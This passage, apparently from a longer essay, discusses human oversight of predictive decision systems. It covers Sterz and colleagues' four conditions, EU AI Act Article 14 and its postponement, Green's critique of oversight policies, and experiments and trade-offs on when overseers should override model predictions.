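Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They propose that a person's oversight is effective if and only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. An analyst can lack any one of these while having the other three.

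Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A car parts retailer deliberately created a pseudo-option by ignoring its merchants' overrides in randomly chosen shops. The merchants knew as much about the parts in those shops as in the others, but could not act on that knowledge there. Yet profits were higher in those shops, so power over a prediction does not guarantee a better result.

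To have epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do), an analyst with outside information must know the fact and also know that the model does not already account for it. The planner who corrects for a road closure already in the forecast has the authority, attention and will to get it right, and lacks only the knowledge that the model has changed.

A person with self-control can decide on any available course of action and carry it out. A nurse at the end of a double shift may lack that self-control. She notices that a patient has become confused, knows that the hospital's risk score ignores confusion, and means to report it, but is so tired that she forgets. Sterz and colleagues also count it as a lack of self-control when a job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles. Because the job causes the problem,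 a more conscientious employee may not solve it.

Fitting intentions are those that suit the role. The bail judges who followed more recommendations to detain people just before an election are a fairly clear example of pressure on those intentions. Their powers and the information in their files had presumably not changed, but a release that went wrong could now hurt them more. Ordinary management can create similar pressure, since a caseworker whose manager counts closed cases has a reason to accept the score and move on. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that where employers measure throughput, overriding should not harm a person's career.

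The first three conditions are also roughly what philosophers require for moral responsibility, so Sterz and colleagues sum up effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An organisation therefore cannot make someone answerable just by naming them. A reviewer is not to blame for an error if they had no real choice or could not have known about it. People in this position seem to sense this. In an experiment with a simulated drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash.

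The four conditions are better for finding out why oversight fails than for proving that it works. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is "sufficient", because this depends on the setting. A judge may feel well informed about a defendant and still give too much weight to a missing phone number. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, assess oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three increasingly demanding achievements: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and having the person and system together do better than either alone. An analyst who catches every broken leg has achieved the second, but must also leave sound predictions alone to achieve the third.

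### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, but not a bakery's sales forecast. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, these systems must be designed so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Under the second paragraph, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so more accurate predictions matter only as far as they serve that aim. Under the third, oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider, who supplies the system, can build these measures in or specify them for the deployer, who uses it.

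The fourth paragraph contains most of what affects an analyst. The provider must supply the system in such a way that its overseers can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret its output correctly
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
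- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

Clauses (a) and (d) matter most for outside information. The most useful limitation to disclose under (a) would be a list of the model's inputs, but the clause does not specifically mention one. Monitoring the system will not reveal an airport's new flight path over a suburb if neither the inputs nor the estimates change. Clause (d) lets an overseer act on such a fact and does not limit the grounds for doing so. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) accordingly gives recruiters a checklist that includes whether overseers can override outputs outside predefined exceptional cases, for example when the software has misread a CV. The stop button in (e) is more useful against a software fault, like the one that caused Allegheny County's wrong risk scores.

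The fifth paragraph covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as facial images. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers who consider this requirement disproportionate can waive it for police, border and asylum authorities. In Detroit, such a rule would have helped only if the second reviewer had not repeated the first one's mistake.

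None of this applies yet. The obligations for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. The wording of Article 14 did not change. Systems on the market before these dates have to comply only if their design later changes significantly, so a private employer could use an old hiring tool indefinitely without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

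An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Read literally, the rule would not apply if a clerk approved every output. European regulators have therefore said that token human involvement does not count, and some guidance treats a reviewer agreeing with the system too often as a sign that the decision is really automated. That guidance gives reviewers a bad incentive to override the model just to look independent, and Meehl's arithmetic shows that overriding an accurate model too often makes the results less accurate.

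Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in the 2021 version that Green cites, requires federal agencies to have a human make the final decision whenever the likely impact is high or very high. The AI Act requires only that a person be able to override the system.

### Do these rules protect bad tools?

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. In his view, they all assume without evidence that people can do what the policies expect.

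He cites research showing that people often follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. Explanations of a model's output have not reliably helped people use it, and have sometimes made them trust wrong output more. In simulated cases, risk scores have also led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. This is a problem if a person is supposed to consider what the model leaves out, because the score draws attention away from those factors.

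Green argues that the rules then do harm, because an agency can keep a doubtful tool it would otherwise have to improve or give up by saying that a human makes the final decision. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing. The court relied on judges' discretion to deal with the score's errors. It also upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use a score unless it can change sentences, and in that case its quality matters.

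Before an agency could use a model, Green would require it to justify in writing why the model suits the decision, and to show in experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee the model and decide better with it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the starting point depends on how much the decision needs individual judgement and how trustworthy the model is.

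| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Model is trustworthy | Mainly or only the model | People, with the model only as far as research shows a benefit |
| Model is less trustworthy | People, with the model only as far as research shows a benefit | People alone |

If a model leaves out something essential, Green says the agency should change the model or stop using it. That is right for recurring influences, which is why a bakery adds a variable for road closures. It does not work for rare events such as a broken leg, because nobody can add a term for every one, and giving up a good model because of them would cause more errors than it prevents. Green partly allows for this, since he accepts human supervision of a trustworthy model where a decision needs little discretion. The remaining dispute is over how often facts missing from the model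 matter and whether supervisors recognise them.

Sterz and colleagues find the evidence on human oversight mixed rather than negative, and cite studies in which operators did find a system's errors. Green himself acknowledges that Allegheny County's call screeners overrode many wrong scores. The design of the task also matters. Explaining a model's reasoning has often failed to help, but in Balakrishnan's demand experiments, simply knowing which input the algorithm used helped participants. Analysts need to know a model's inputs to recognise information it doesn't have.

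Some design improvements don't help people use information the model lacks. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the model proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This method has made decisions more accurate in some tasks. But for Meehl's professor, the set would contain only "goes to the movies", so nobody would review the case. Even if someone who knew about the broken leg did review it, the right answer would not be among the options.

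Gaube and colleagues offer a more constructive answer to Green, who uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment of each decision. They also include people who look for patterns across many cases and can have the model retrained, and compliance officers who enforce legal duties. Allegheny County needed people looking for patterns. Its screeners corrected individual cases without discovering that the software was broken, which someone comparing scores with family histories across hundreds of calls might have noticed. Gaube and colleagues concede much to Green, who also wants institutions to take over responsibility from the person at the screen.

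His demand for evidence first has two weaknesses. It treats human decisions as the safe default while the evidence is missing, yet an estimated 90% of the bail judges in one large city did worse than a simple points score. The experiments he proposes would also tend to underestimate the value of outside information, because participants in a laboratory usually see the same file as the model and don't get anything extra, such as a phone call about a child. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most research on oversight is still either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A randomised trial in a working agency, like Grimon and Mills's with child-protection workers, is a better test, but the agency has to start using the model to run the trial.

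### Do overseers correct wrong predictions?

Recent experiments mostly support Green's doubts. In the 2025 trial in Pakistan, errors planted in ChatGPT's recommendations misled even physicians who had trained to use AI critically. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* is also discouraging, but an agreement rate is weak evidence by itself because it includes people who would have chosen the same candidate without advice.

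In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues avoided this problem by including a group that received no advice. They first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and decide how much borrowed money to return. For each task, they trained a "generic" model to predict the results from six characteristics, including gender and nationality, and a "fair" model that left out those two. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking then chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people. Some saw a generic model's recommendations, some saw a fair model's, and some decided alone.

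The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals that relying on such a model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them which characteristics it favoured. The professionals still followed it as often as others followed a fair model. In its summary of the study, the European Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

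These professionals had the power to reject the advice and knew what was wrong with it, so their intentions are a more likely explanation. They earned more if the applicants they chose did well, and the generic models were right about 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the fair ones, so a professional who wanted accuracy had a reason to follow the discriminatory model. The researchers caution that they did not check these accuracy figures on separate data. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. An employer who asks the same person to find the best performers and prevent discrimination should not expect both without saying which comes first.

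### How much freedom should an overseer have?

The same experiment shows that discretion can allow bias into decisions. The researchers deliberately left gender and nationality out of the fair models, but the professionals could see both. Models that included them were more accurate, so the fair models lacked information that was useful for prediction. The fair models reduced gender bias in the professionals' choices but not bias by nationality. Italians tended to prefer Italians and Germans tended to prefer Germans, and nothing prevented them from overriding a recommendation for that reason. An organisation therefore has to tell its analysts which facts the model is missing by accident and which were left out on purpose.

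Discretion also produces inconsistency. Green describes an old dilemma for judges, social workers and other officials who apply public policy to individuals. They must treat everyone by the same rules and also respond to each person's circumstances, but the more they adjust for circumstances, the less uniformly they apply the rules. Studies he cites from several American jurisdictions found that judges often made harsher decisions for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

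Some organisations might therefore allow overrides only on listed grounds, such as a serious injury or the closure of an applicant's employer. Such facts resemble Meehl's plaster cast, because a colleague can check them and they mean much the same for everyone. The professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study wanted better guidance on when to override, which a list would also provide. But a list does not remove all prejudice, since a loan officer can still choose which applicants' employers to phone.

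The argument for broader grounds for overriding a prediction is that the most valuable fact may be one nobody thought to list. Allegheny County's screeners could not have named a permitted reason for correcting the wrong scores, because they did not know the software was at fault. A strict list may also conflict with Article 14, which refers to overriding "in any particular situation", though no court has yet had to decide this.

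Letting people override a model for any reason can give better or worse predictions than limiting them to listed grounds, depending on how they use the extra freedom. Suppose a lender's officers make ten overrides on listed grounds, and eight are right and two are wrong. They gain six correct predictions. With complete freedom, they would make eight more overrides based on facts missing from the list and be right in seven, which gains another six. But they would also override 30 predictions on a general impression of the applicant and be right in only ten, a net loss of ten. Their total gain would then be two instead of six. Complete freedom would be the better rule if they made fewer than 18 overrides on general impressions, with the same success rate.

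The lender can try to let officers act on facts while discouraging them from acting on impressions. It could let officers reopen any case for any reason, but require them to name a fact that a colleague can check before they change the decision, and to get a supervisor's approval if the fact is not on the list. Green mentions written justifications and supervisors' approval among the existing practices that researchers should test. These requirements would have hindered the screeners in Allegheny County, whose evidence was often a whole phone call rather than a single fact, so a hotline may need looser requirements than a lender.

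If the purpose is to protect defendants, the grounds for overriding the model can also depend on whether the judge wants to release or detain. A court could let judges release a defendant for any reason they put in writing, but require a specific, verified fact before they detain someone the model recommends releasing. That would limit the overrides that worry Green most, since judges in several places have used their discretion mainly to jail people the score would have released. It would also lose some accuracy when a judge's unexplained suspicion was right, and lawmakers would have to decide how many additional offences to accept in order to jail fewer people before trial.
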